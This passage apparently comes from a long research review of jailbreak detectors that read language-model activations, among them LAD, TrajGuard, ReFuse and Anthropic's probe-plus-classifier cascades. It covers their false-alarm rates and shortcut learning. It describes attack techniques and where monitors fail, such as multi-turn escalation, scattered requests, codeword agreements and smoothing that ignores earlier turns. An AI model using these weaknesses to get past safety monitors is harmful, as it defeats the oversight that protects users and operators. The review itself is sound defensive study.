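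Kulkarni attributes the low detection rate to a difference in the attacks. In the synthetic conversations, the attacker turns toward harm about 81% of the way through, and the activation then moves sharply. In the real ones, which come from LMSYS, the first flagged message appears on average 26% of the way through, and the activation moves more evenly. The early flags are consistent with the source of the data. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the beginning.

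The labels are also a problem, because a flagged message isn't necessarily a jailbreak. Zheng and colleagues report that 62% of the 54,427 conversations with flagged messages in the full collection contain sexual content, and that the moderation service missed many harmful conversations. The real "attacks" may therefore include plain requests for sexual content without any steering, and some of the "harmless" conversations may be harmful. LAD's detection rate of 47–71% on this data is a poor estimate of its rate on real multi-step jailbreaks, which could be higher or lower.

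### What happens when a source is missing

Kulkarni also left each source out of the training data in turn and tested LAD on that source. The ranges cover the four monitored models.

| Source left out | Its attacks flagged | Its harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 18–55% | 12–48% |
| LMSYS | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 0% | No harmless conversations |

A detector trained on two of the sources flagged everything when the third was LMSYS and nothing when it was SafeDialBench. If attacks shared a general pattern of restlessness, the detector should have had some success on the third source. Kulkarni concludes that each source contains a distinct kind of attack and that the training data must include all of them.

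A less favourable explanation for the SafeDialBench result is that LAD learned to recognise the source's style. Since the source has no harmless conversations, a classifier can flag everything in that style without being wrong. LAD caught 99.5–100% of these attacks when it had trained on others from the same source. Learning the style would explain the rise from 0% to nearly 100%, but so could real differences between the attacks. Harmless conversations written in the same style would help to decide between the two explanations.

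LAD doesn't transfer between monitored models either. Even when the classifier used only the five measures, training it on one model and testing it on another gave an average F1 score of 50%. A likely reason is that distances have different scales in different models, so a path length that is unusual in Gemma may be ordinary in Llama. An operator has to collect activations and train a new classifier for each model, and again after each model update. Training the trees takes less than 30 seconds without a graphics processor, so most of the effort goes into obtaining representative labelled conversations.

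Kulkarni tested evasion only in simulation, by altering stored activations instead of having an attacker write new messages, so how well LAD would work against an adaptive attacker is still unknown.

### The best mixed result

LAD achieves its best overall result with Qwen 2.5 32B and all three sources in the training data, detecting 89.4% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.4%. The test set contains 963 attacks and 834 harmless conversations, so LAD detects about 861 attacks and raises about 20 false alarms. The three off-the-shelf text filters did much worse on the same conversations, but none of them had been trained on this data.

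The detection rate is an average over three sources, so it depends on how many attacks each one contributes. SafeDialBench supplies 200 of the 963 attacks. Of the other 763, most of which are synthetic, LAD caught about 661, or 87%. An operator whose users resemble those in the LMSYS conversations should expect a rate closer to the 55% reported for that source.

The false positive rate of 2.4% does not match the results for each source. On Qwen, LAD flagged 2.0% of the 200 harmless synthetic conversations and 5.4% of the harmless real ones. If there are 634 harmless real conversations, as Kulkarni writes, that makes about 38 false alarms among 834 conversations, or 4.6%.

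Some real conversations are apparently labelled differently in the two sets of results. The detection rates by model for real attacks are all possible with 132 attacks, but not with the 166 that Kulkarni describes. With 132, the total number of conversations flagged on Qwen is about 880, the same as in the combined result, so the classifier's flags were probably identical. Perhaps the combined result counts a conversation as an attack even if the moderation service flagged only the model's replies, while the results by source count it only if the service flagged a user message. The false positive rate is nearly twice as high with the second way of counting. The 5.4% on real conversations is more informative for planning than either average.

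### Labels for each turn

Kulkarni tested how much the three labels help by replacing them with a single label for each conversation. On synthetic data, LAD then caught every attack but flagged 50–59% of the harmless conversations. With the original labels, it caught 96–98% of the attacks and flagged 0.5–2% of the harmless conversations.

Labelling every turn of an attack as adversarial mislabels the harmless ones, such as the opening questions about late deliveries. The classifier then learns to flag similar questions in harmless conversations, which causes false alarms because one flagged turn is enough to flag the whole conversation.

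Kulkarni concludes that three-phase labels are essential. But the experiment both removes the pivoting category and stops labelling turns separately. Showing that the pivoting category is necessary would require comparing the three labels with a version that still labels every turn, but only as benign or adversarial.

Labels for whole conversations can work when a detector gives each conversation a single score. Hu and colleagues' hierarchical text detector does this. They trained it using only such labels, and it performed well on other data. LAD scores each turn separately, so it needs labels showing which turns are harmful.

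### Path length and the number of turns

Path length never decreases as a conversation continues. If conversation B went on in the same way for 15 steps instead of three, its path length would equal A's, even though the user never changed course. So if attacks in the test data have more messages than harmless conversations, path length will separate the two even if the attacks' individual steps are no larger.

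*PsychoPass* shows how large this effect can be. It studied 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks and tried to predict which would succeed from each conversation's path through text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning or wording of a message. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight. The AUC was 0.991 when the classifier knew the number of turns, and nearly the same when it didn't, because it relied on path length instead. When the researchers compared only the first six turns of conversations with at least six, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

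Some signal therefore remained after correcting for length, but most of the original result came from length. The study compares successful attacks with failed ones and includes neither harmless conversations nor activations from the attacked model, so its numbers don't apply to LAD. However, LAD has the same mathematical problem, because both methods add up step sizes.

Kulkarni recognised the problem and removed the turn number from LAD's inputs, which improved detection. However, the remaining measures still reveal it. The mean step is the path length divided by t − 1, so

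path length / mean step = t − 1

For conversation A, this is 15/5 = 3, so the user has sent four messages. Many decision trees together can approximate this division, although a single tree doesn't divide one input by another.

An earlier version of LAD also appears to have relied on the turn number. Kulkarni replaced Gemma's activations with 65,536 features from a sparse autoencoder and measured how much each input contributed to the classifier's decisions. All the trajectory measures together accounted for 6.1%, and the turn number alone, the most important single input, for 4.6%. In synthetic attacks the harmful turns come near the end, so a classifier can learn that late turns are suspicious unless the training data contain enough harmless conversations of the same length.

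For gradual escalation, Kulkarni asked for conversations of 10 to 14 messages, about half of them written by the user. The paper doesn't give the length of the harmless synthetic conversations, so readers can't tell how much of the increase from 76.2% to 93.8% comes from larger movements and how much from conversation length.

Length could also explain the false alarms on real conversations. Kulkarni selected only LMSYS conversations with at least seven user messages, although the full collection averages 2.0 turns. The synthetic escalation attacks have about five to seven user messages. A classifier that has learned from them to associate a long path with an attack may flag a real conversation just because it is long. Differences in style or subject could also cause the false alarms, and Kulkarni doesn't separate these causes.

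The length control on the real conversations is more reassuring. Every LMSYS conversation in the test, with or without an attack, has at least seven user messages. Kulkarni divided these conversations into three groups by length and measured how LAD performed on each after mixed training.

| User turns | Real attacks flagged | Harmless real conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 53–58% | 4.6–5.7% |
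| 11–20 | 55–66% | 3.9–6.1% |
| 21 or more | 31–42% | 0–2.9% |

After mixed training, LAD flags the longest harmless conversations least often. It would flag them most often if it were mainly counting turns, so length alone doesn't explain its decisions on real conversations. The detection rate also falls in the longest group, which is a practical weakness in a method meant for long conversations. Kulkarni suggests that harmless movement accumulates in these conversations and makes the attacks stand out less.

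These results don't settle the question for the synthetic data, where the five measures improved detection. A direct test would cut attacks and harmless conversations to the same number of user messages and measure the gain again. Another would use only the current activation and the turn number as inputs. If that raised detection to nearly 93.8%, the distances would be adding very little.

Harmless conversations should also match the attacks in subject. *SafeDream* (2026), a study of early jailbreak detection, took the subject of each attack's first user message and had a model write a harmless conversation about it with a similar number of turns. This controls for length, but only partly for subject, because an attack may begin with late deliveries and end with forged documents while the harmless conversation stays on deliveries. A closer match would be a conversation in which a logistics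 manager asks about deliveries, customs checks and shipping documents in the same order as the attack, but wants to fill in the documents correctly.

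## Monitoring the answer as it is written

NeuroFilter and LAD check the model's activations at the end of each user message, before the model replies. A detector can also check them while the model writes its reply. To write the phishing notice, the model has to combine the bank's voice, the urgency and the link in one text, even if the user never asked it to deceive anyone. A harmful combination may therefore appear in the activations during the reply even if it was absent at the end of the prompt, as happened in the hidden-word jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

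Waiting for more of the answer delays the warning. If a detector needs 50 tokens, the model has already written roughly 35 words, and a user who sees the text appear live has read them. This delay matters much more if the harmful answer is a single fact than if it is a long set of instructions. The operator can hold back each stretch of text until the detector has scored it, but then every harmless user waits longer too.

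Monitoring individual answers may miss some multi-step jailbreaks. Each reply to a split request can be harmless by itself, and in the Microsoft experiments a probe classified the five Crescendo answers as mostly harmless even when they were complete.

### Drift toward a harmful region

*TrajGuard* (Findings of the ACL, July 2026) describes a detector that follows the answer token by token. The researchers first ran 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the monitored model. In each of the eight layers where jailbreaks stand out most, they recorded the centre and spread of each group's activations. They did not use harmful answers because models often refuse to write them, so the detector compares answer tokens with instruction tokens.

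At each new token, the detector measures the distance from the activation to both centres, using a version of the Mahalanobis distance that Derya and Sunar also used. The risk in one layer is

r = distance to the harmless centre − distance to the harmful centre

which rises as the activation leaves the harmless region and approaches the harmful one. Within each layer, the detector averages r over the last eight tokens after dropping extreme values. It then averages the layers to get one number r̄ₜ and smooths it over time:

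pₜ = α · r̄ₜ + (1 − α) · pₜ₋₁

The detector raises an alarm when p stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row. For example, suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and p starts at 0. If r̄ takes the values 0.4, 1.6, 2, 2 and 2, then p is 0.2, 0.9, 1.45, 1.73 and 1.86, so the alarm comes at the fifth token.

An alarm pauses the model while a judge reads the prompt and the unfinished answer as text and decides whether they are safe. In the main tests, the judge is the monitored model with special instructions. If the judge finds the text unsafe, the answer ends there. Otherwise the model continues, and the detector resets p so that the same harmless drift doesn't cause a second alarm a moment later.

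### What the 95% figure measures

The researchers tested TrajGuard against 12 attacks, each with 100 harmful requests, on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They report an average defence rate of 95%, which is the share of attacks that failed, not the share detected. On average, TrajGuard lowered the attack success rate from 65% to 5%, so it stopped roughly 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

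Only one of the 12 attacks, ActorAttack, is multi-turn. TrajGuard cut its success rate from 79% to 9%, while Qwen3Guard, the best of the competing text filters, cut it to 21%. However, the text filters received only the prompt, while TrajGuard's judge also reads the answer. The comparison therefore supports reading the answer, but it can't show that activations reveal more than the answer's text.

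Removing one component at a time shows more clearly what the activations contribute. Without the judge, the activation monitor raised the false positive rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points. When the researchers instead removed the activation monitor and had the judge check the text every 40 tokens, the rate rose by 1.0 point, the same as with the full system, but each answer was delayed by 750 milliseconds, compared with 190 for the full system. The researchers don't report how many attacks succeeded in these two versions. Using the activations to decide when to call the judge clearly saves time, but it is unknown whether they also catch attacks that the periodic judge would miss.

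Some of the remaining failures came from the judge. An average of 14% of attacks still succeeded for Cipher, which encodes the request, and DeepInception, which hides it in nested stories. When the researchers used a Qwen3Guard judge they had trained on other examples of these two attacks, the rates fell to 7% for Cipher and 2.5% for DeepInception. The activation monitor had therefore probably flagged many of the successful attacks, and the original judge had dismissed the alarms.

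The reported delay of 5.2 milliseconds per token is an average for Vicuna-7B. Nearly all of it comes from the judge, since the activation monitor alone added 0.8 milliseconds to a whole answer. The delay therefore depends on how often harmless users trigger an alarm. The system called the judge 0.06 times per prompt for everyday instructions from Alpaca and 0.47 times per prompt for XSTest, whose prompts sound dangerous but are harmless. The undefended model already refused 37% of the XSTest prompts, and TrajGuard raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points.

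Detection took an average of 18 tokens for the attack detected soonest, 48 for ActorAttack and 86 for DeepInception. An answer that opens with a harmless introduction may still be harmless at token 48, but the researchers didn't measure how much harmful content the model had written by then.

Another detector can act sooner, but in a narrower case: *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) deals with attackers who write the opening of the model's answer, so that the model continues as if it had already agreed. A probe on the first few tokens the model then generates had an AUC between 0.968 and 1.000 on seven models. Stopping the flagged answers reduced the success of these attacks to zero. The attacks used standard openings, in which the model appears to have agreed from the first token, whereas an answer in a multi-step jailbreak may become harmful only gradually.

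Many tests of answer detectors use stored answers, which the monitored model reads but did not write. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) also describes a test in which a probe scored answers as the model Ling-3.0 freely wrote them. The probe remained effective and worked considerably better with a stronger version of the model.

### Answer positions before any text exists

A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blank "mask" tokens and fills them in over several rounds, many at a time. Each blank position has its own activation from the start, and this activation depends on the prompt. An ordinary language model, by contrast, has no activations for words it has not yet reached.

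Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, use these activations to detect a jailbreak before the model has written anything. They train one linear classifier on the average activation of the prompt's tokens and another on the average activation of the blank answer positions. Their detector, ReFuse, combines the two probabilities of harm:

score = λ · p(prompt) + (1 − λ) · p(answer positions)

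The researchers choose λ and the threshold on separate validation data.

On the model LLaDA-8B, nine kinds of attack succeeded 63.3% of the time on average without a defence, 11.3% with the prompt classifier alone and 3.3% with ReFuse. The answer classifier alone did about as well as the prompt classifier, but the two missed different attacks. PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, got past the prompt classifier 1.7% of the time and the answer classifier 30% of the time. DIJA, which mixes mask tokens into the prompt and applies only to diffusion models, got past the prompt classifier 63% of the time and the answer classifier 6% of the time.

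With ReFuse, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary benchmark questions. On XSTest, the refusal rate rose from 12.2% to 15.6%. ReFuse was less effective on another diffusion model, Dream-7B, where 13.2% of attacks still succeeded. Most of these successes came from ReNeLLM, which nests a harmful request inside a harmless-looking task and worked 87% of the time.

ReFuse doesn't lose warning time, but it needs an extra pass through the model before the answer starts. Its answer positions hold an early representation of a reply, so they might show the result of combining the scattered parts of an attack. The study used only single-prompt attacks, so it is not yet known whether this works over several turns.

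### Reading the answer with its question

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are text classifiers trained on synthetic examples, which models write according to a list of permitted and prohibited content. The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

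*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic then improved the system. Testers had got past the separate classifiers by scattering a request through harmless material or by disguising the answer. These attacks also made the model less capable. On difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and another lowered it to 49%, which suggests that some disguises leave an attacker with a much more capable model than others do.

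The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It checks the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. If a user and the model have agreed to call a dangerous chemical a food flavouring, the answer may look innocent unless it is read with that agreement. Requests split into scattered pieces also became easier to recognise once the model started to answer, because the model often put the pieces back together in a form that the classifier had learned to block.

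Paid testers then tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well about one time in four.

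The exchange classifier increased the computation needed for the safeguards by 50%, because it uses a larger model to check the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reduced this with a cascade of two classifiers. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to stop the answer. The small classifier's threshold can be low, because a false alarm only adds some computation.

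The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the large one. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. To save much more, the researchers had to reduce the compute used in the first stage.

### A probe for unfinished answers

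Anthropic had already tested cheaper first stages in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained detectors for requests about biological weapons on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. One was a linear probe that smoothed its token scores with a moving average:

eₜ = 0.5 · sₜ + 0.5 · eₜ₋₁

where sₜ is the score at token t. The highest value of e became the score of the whole prompt. This worked better than averaging the activations over the whole prompt.

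The probe's performance fell between that of two separate text classifiers, which use about 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. The probe adds almost no compute. Retraining a copy of the monitored model's last layer worked better, about as well as a classifier that uses a quarter of the model's compute. Using either the probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade reduced total compute by more than a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy. These detectors read only prompts, and no testers attacked them directly.

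The newer probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reads the answer. In the development tests, it used the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Training it was harder because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose the phisher and the bank's copywriter have the same conversation about notices and links, but only the phisher then gets a fraudulent email. The phisher's exchange is labelled "harmful" and the copywriter's "harmless", although they begin identically. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening.

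The researchers made two changes to avoid this. During training, they average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token has less effect. They also give each position a weight in the training loss that depends on its smoothed score z:

weight of position t = exp(zₜ) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 in the harmless opening and 2 in the harmful email, the weights would be 0.007 and 0.993. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in the training loss. In a harmless exchange, any position with a high score receives most of the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token average because it requires storing only one number.

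Kulkarni dealt with the same difficulty by labelling every turn. The weighted loss needs no such labels, but it does little to train the probe to give a high score before the exchange contains something that sets it apart from a harmless one. LAD, by contrast, is meant to detect steering before the harmful request.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with thresholds set to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers. This probe did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Using fewer layers, or leaving out either change to the training, made the results worse.

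The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point in the answer. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed, since the user can receive harmful text before a late flag.

Combining the probe's score with the large text classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with the large text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the activations apparently added information that the text classifier was not using. The researchers chose the best weighting on the test data, which makes the result somewhat optimistic, but equal weights did almost as well. This is more direct evidence that activations add information than TrajGuard provides, because the text classifier reads the same exchange as the probe and had the same kind of training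 data.

### The combined system

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a text classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × text classifier

With a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a strongly negative score from the text classifier can outweigh a probe score that suggests a jailbreak.

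| System | Cost relative to the old system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

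Two published abstracts of *Constitutional Classifiers++* give different figures because they describe different rows of this table. The full paper's abstract describes the system with the probe and reports a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with the exchange classifier, a refusal rate of 0.05% and more than 1,700 hours of testing. The abstract on the ICLR conference website describes the cascade of text classifiers and reports a 5.4-fold reduction, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 queries. It presents probes as a further experiment.

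The table is strong evidence that the probe saves money, but weaker evidence that it makes the system safer. At the cascade's rate of 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, testers making 198,000 queries would find at most one vulnerability about half the time. The protected models also differed, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between rounds. The refusal rate was slightly higher with the probe than for the cascade without it.

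Anthropic says that no tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on a majority of the target questions, and the one high-risk vulnerability met that definition by getting the model to answer at least six of eight. Anthropic's claim holds only under the stricter standard that an attack must get answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

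The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real conversations without acting on them. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for one month, beginning on 1 December 2025. The refusal rate covers all traffic, so a few of the refusals may have been correct. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic for further checking. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the computation used by Claude Opus 4. But the system is meant to detect requests about one group of weapons, and a detector for fraud or hacking would have to deal with many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

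### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their probes for detecting cyberattack requests separately on long prompts and multi-turn conversations. They monitored only the input and did not test whether a probe could stop an answer partway through. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and the attacks among them had a harmful request inserted. The multi-turn attacks began with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and became openly malicious. The harmless conversations developed similarly but never became malicious.

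The probe that the researchers selected for further tests computes a weighted average of the token scores in every ten-token window and uses the highest average. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text of each prompt.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
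|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The selected probe handled long prompts well, even though the researchers trained it only on short ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe did worse on multi-turn conversations, missing about a quarter of the attacks even though its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the conversations from their text, missed about half as many attacks but flagged more harmless conversations.

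The false positive rates for conversations are imprecise. All of them are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had only 61 harmless conversations. The selected probe would then have raised seven false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate would run from about 6% to 22%. The researchers chose the probes' thresholds mainly to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic, which they weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A different threshold would change the balance between false alarms and missed attacks for any probe, including the one that uses the moving average.

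These multi-turn attacks also end with an explicitly malicious message. A detector can catch them by recognising that message, so the results don't show how it would handle a split request that never becomes explicit.

A cascade improved the balance between cost and accuracy, as one did at Anthropic. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe's scores were least certain, the combined error was lower than either detector's alone, though the margins of error were wide. A similar cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every case.

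### What deployed systems use

No published description of a deployed system shows it using a sequence of concepts. The published designs from Anthropic and Google score tokens for general harm or for one kind of misuse, then smooth the scores or pick out the highest. *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026) likewise describes recent production monitors as combining readings from many positions. A GAVEL rule could record that text in a bank's voice appeared in one turn and a link in another, and check whether the two are harmful together, but none of these methods does this.

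The smoothing also gives almost no weight to any but the most recent tokens. In the 2025 formula, the score from ten tokens earlier has a weight of 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. These probes can therefore use information from earlier turns only if attention has already brought it into the current activation. A multi-step jailbreak that leaves no sign of harm in that activation will not show up in the smoothed score.

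Google is known to use probes in Gemini, but the public evidence on Anthropic's newest models is less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes classifiers that block risky exchanges about biology and cybersecurity. Its executive summary doesn't specify whether they read activations. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic had introduced its current filtering system earlier in the year, after upgrades that made it more reliable and much cheaper. That timing is consistent with *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but doesn't show that Anthropic uses every part of the published design.

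The low refusal rate measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't carry over to these models. When Fable 5 came out in June, asking "What is protein?" switched the newsletter's writer to a less capable model, although the question worked normally a day later. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic has chosen a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and will continue to block some harmless uses. Coverage has also been incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic began using blocking classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

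## False alarms, transfer and attackers who adapt

Tests of jailbreak detectors usually contain a much higher share of attacks than ordinary traffic does. LAD's best result, a detection rate of 89.4% at a false positive rate of 2.4%, comes from Kulkarni's test set, where more than half of the conversations were attacks. About 98% of the detector's flags were correct there, but if attacks are rare, most of its flags will be false alarms.

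### When attacks are rare

Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 conversations are attacks. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the example, and the real one will differ between services. The detector flags about 9 of the 10 attacks, along with 2.4% of the 99,990 harmless conversations, or about 2,400. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of conversations that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. Here it is 0.37%, or one correct flag in about 270. A flag does make an attack about 37 times as likely as before, but the starting probability was only one in 10,000. If 1% of conversations were attacks, precision would be 27%.

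Catching the tenth attack would raise precision only from 0.37% to 0.41%, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double it. A stricter second check on the flagged conversations can reduce false alarms much further. The table assumes this check confirms 90% of the real attacks it receives.

| Procedure | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | 2,400 | 0.4% |
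| Second check dismisses 90% of false alarms | 8 | 240 | 3% |
| Second check dismisses 99% of false alarms | 8 | 24 | 25% |

The cascades at Anthropic and Google use the same principle. However, an operator can't use the second check's false positive rate on ordinary traffic to predict its rate in the cascade. The only harmless conversations that reach the second check are those the first detector wrongly flagged, and these are likely to be unusually hard to classify. A text model that wrongly flags 1% of all harmless conversations might wrongly flag 10% of these.

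The operator could raise the detector's threshold instead. In one test on agents, Wang and colleagues set it at the highest score of any harmless conversation in their calibration data. This rules out false alarms on the calibration data, but not on new conversations. With n harmless calibration conversations of the same kind, the chance that the next one scores higher than all of them is 1/(n + 1). A thousand calibration conversations would give an expected false positive rate of about 0.1%, or about 100 false alarms per 100,000 harmless conversations.

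Also, raising the threshold helps only if false alarms tend to score lower than attacks. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that have received malicious instructions from outside content. The detector raised 14 false alarms in a test and gave 12 of them a probability above 0.99. Some came from agents installing security patches, cleaning up files or reading logs, which an intruder might also do after breaking in.

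### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe can also raise false alarms because of shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. If all the attacks are about chemistry and the harmless conversations are about cooking, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting chemistry. Style and length can mislead it in the same way.

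Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token of single prompts. The probes correctly classified at least 98% of new prompts from the same collections as the training prompts, but often failed almost completely on other collections of harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 70B, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on one of these other collections and 0.4% on another.

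The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the requests as harmless. They had apparently learned the wording of harmful requests in their training data. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well on the original collections, with accuracy mostly above 95%.

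These results are strong evidence that testing a probe on the collections that supplied its training data can be misleading, but they don't show that activations contain no information about harm. The harmless training prompts were everyday instructions and factual questions, so the probes could separate them from the harmful prompts without learning anything about harm. A probe trained on harmful requests and their harmless rewrites would have had to learn a different distinction.

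### One label for a whole exchange

He et al. studied shortcuts in probes that monitor the answer as the model writes it. Like Anthropic's newer probe, theirs were trained with only one label per exchange, and exchanges about chemical and biological weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens. A probe can fit such labels by giving a high score to one technical term that is common in harmful exchanges, which leads to the false alarms on expert discussions described earlier.

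Earlier probes still had this problem when their training data included harmless biology conversations, so He and colleagues had their probe average its eight highest-scoring windows. They scored each probe by roughly its average detection rate at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, using a logarithmic scale to give very low false positive rates more weight. The table gives this score, out of 100, for their probe and for the design that Kramár and colleagues selected at Google, both monitoring Llama 3.1 8B. He and colleagues trained the Google design on their own data.

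| Test | He and colleagues' probe | Google's design |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks against ordinary WildChat conversations | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| Harmful against harmless biology conversations | 68.3 | 19.6 |
| Chemical attacks against WildChat conversations on other subjects | 87.6 | 77.0 |
| The same chemical attacks against harmless WildChat chemistry questions | 68.0 | 64.4 |

The last two rows use the same attacks and the same source of harmless conversations, but the harmless conversations in the last row are also about chemistry. This lowers the new probe's score by nearly 20 points, so some of its apparent success at detecting dangerous requests must come from recognising chemistry. The new design reduces this problem, most clearly on the biology conversations, but doesn't remove it.

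The researchers also tested whether alarming keywords trigger false alarms. They combined 64 alarming biological terms with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, and had a model write a prompt for each pair. They kept the 448 prompts that a second model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on these prompts than in the main tests. So did a text classifier they had fine-tuned, which suggests that text classifiers can also learn to rely on keywords. On the biology tests in the table, that classifier's average score was 82.4, almost the same as the new probe's 82.1.

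### Controls that would expose a shortcut

Testing a detector on harmless conversations about the same subjects as the attacks, such as the logistics manager's questions about shipping documents, would show whether it responds only to the subject. For the phishing example, the matching harmless conversation would end with a genuine notice.

Kulkarni proposes pairing conversations in this way and subtracting the movement in the harmless one:

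intent shift = shift in the attack − shift in the matched conversation

but leaves the experiment to future work. It would be especially useful for LAD. The five measures of movement on their own caught 87–93% of attacks and flagged 57–74% of harmless conversations. Adding the current activation reduced false alarms to between 2% and 4%, but the activation also contains information about subject and style. Kulkarni argues that LAD doesn't depend on content, because removing the 1,000 most important sparse autoencoder features lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. That left more than 64,000 features, which could still have indicated the subject.

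The paired conversations should also be equally long. *PsychoPass* recommends reporting results before and after equalising length, since the difference shows how much of a detector's performance comes from length alone.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* scores successful and failed attacks separately to find out whether a detector responds to the presence of a malicious instruction or to its effect on the model. If a jailbreak detector gives both groups the same scores, a flag is evidence that someone attempted a jailbreak, but not that the model is about to comply.

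### The same request with different aims

If a security trainer preparing an exercise for bank staff asks for phishing messages in the same words as a fraudster, even a detector that doesn't rely on shortcuts can't tell them apart. Mentioning the exercise will change the traces, but a fraudster can also claim to be preparing one.

What a flag should trigger therefore depends on its precision and on the costs of the possible errors. Let p now be the probability that a flagged conversation is an attack, H the harm that refusing an attack prevents, and c the cost of refusing a harmless user. On average, refusal does more good than harm if

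pH > (1 − p)c

In the rare-attack example, p is 0.37% after the first flag, so H must be about 270 times as large as c to justify a refusal. After the stricter second check, p is 25% and H needs to be only three times as large. An operator could reasonably stop an answer about a weapon of mass destruction after the first flag, but refusing requests flagged as phishing on the same evidence would mostly hurt people doing ordinary work.

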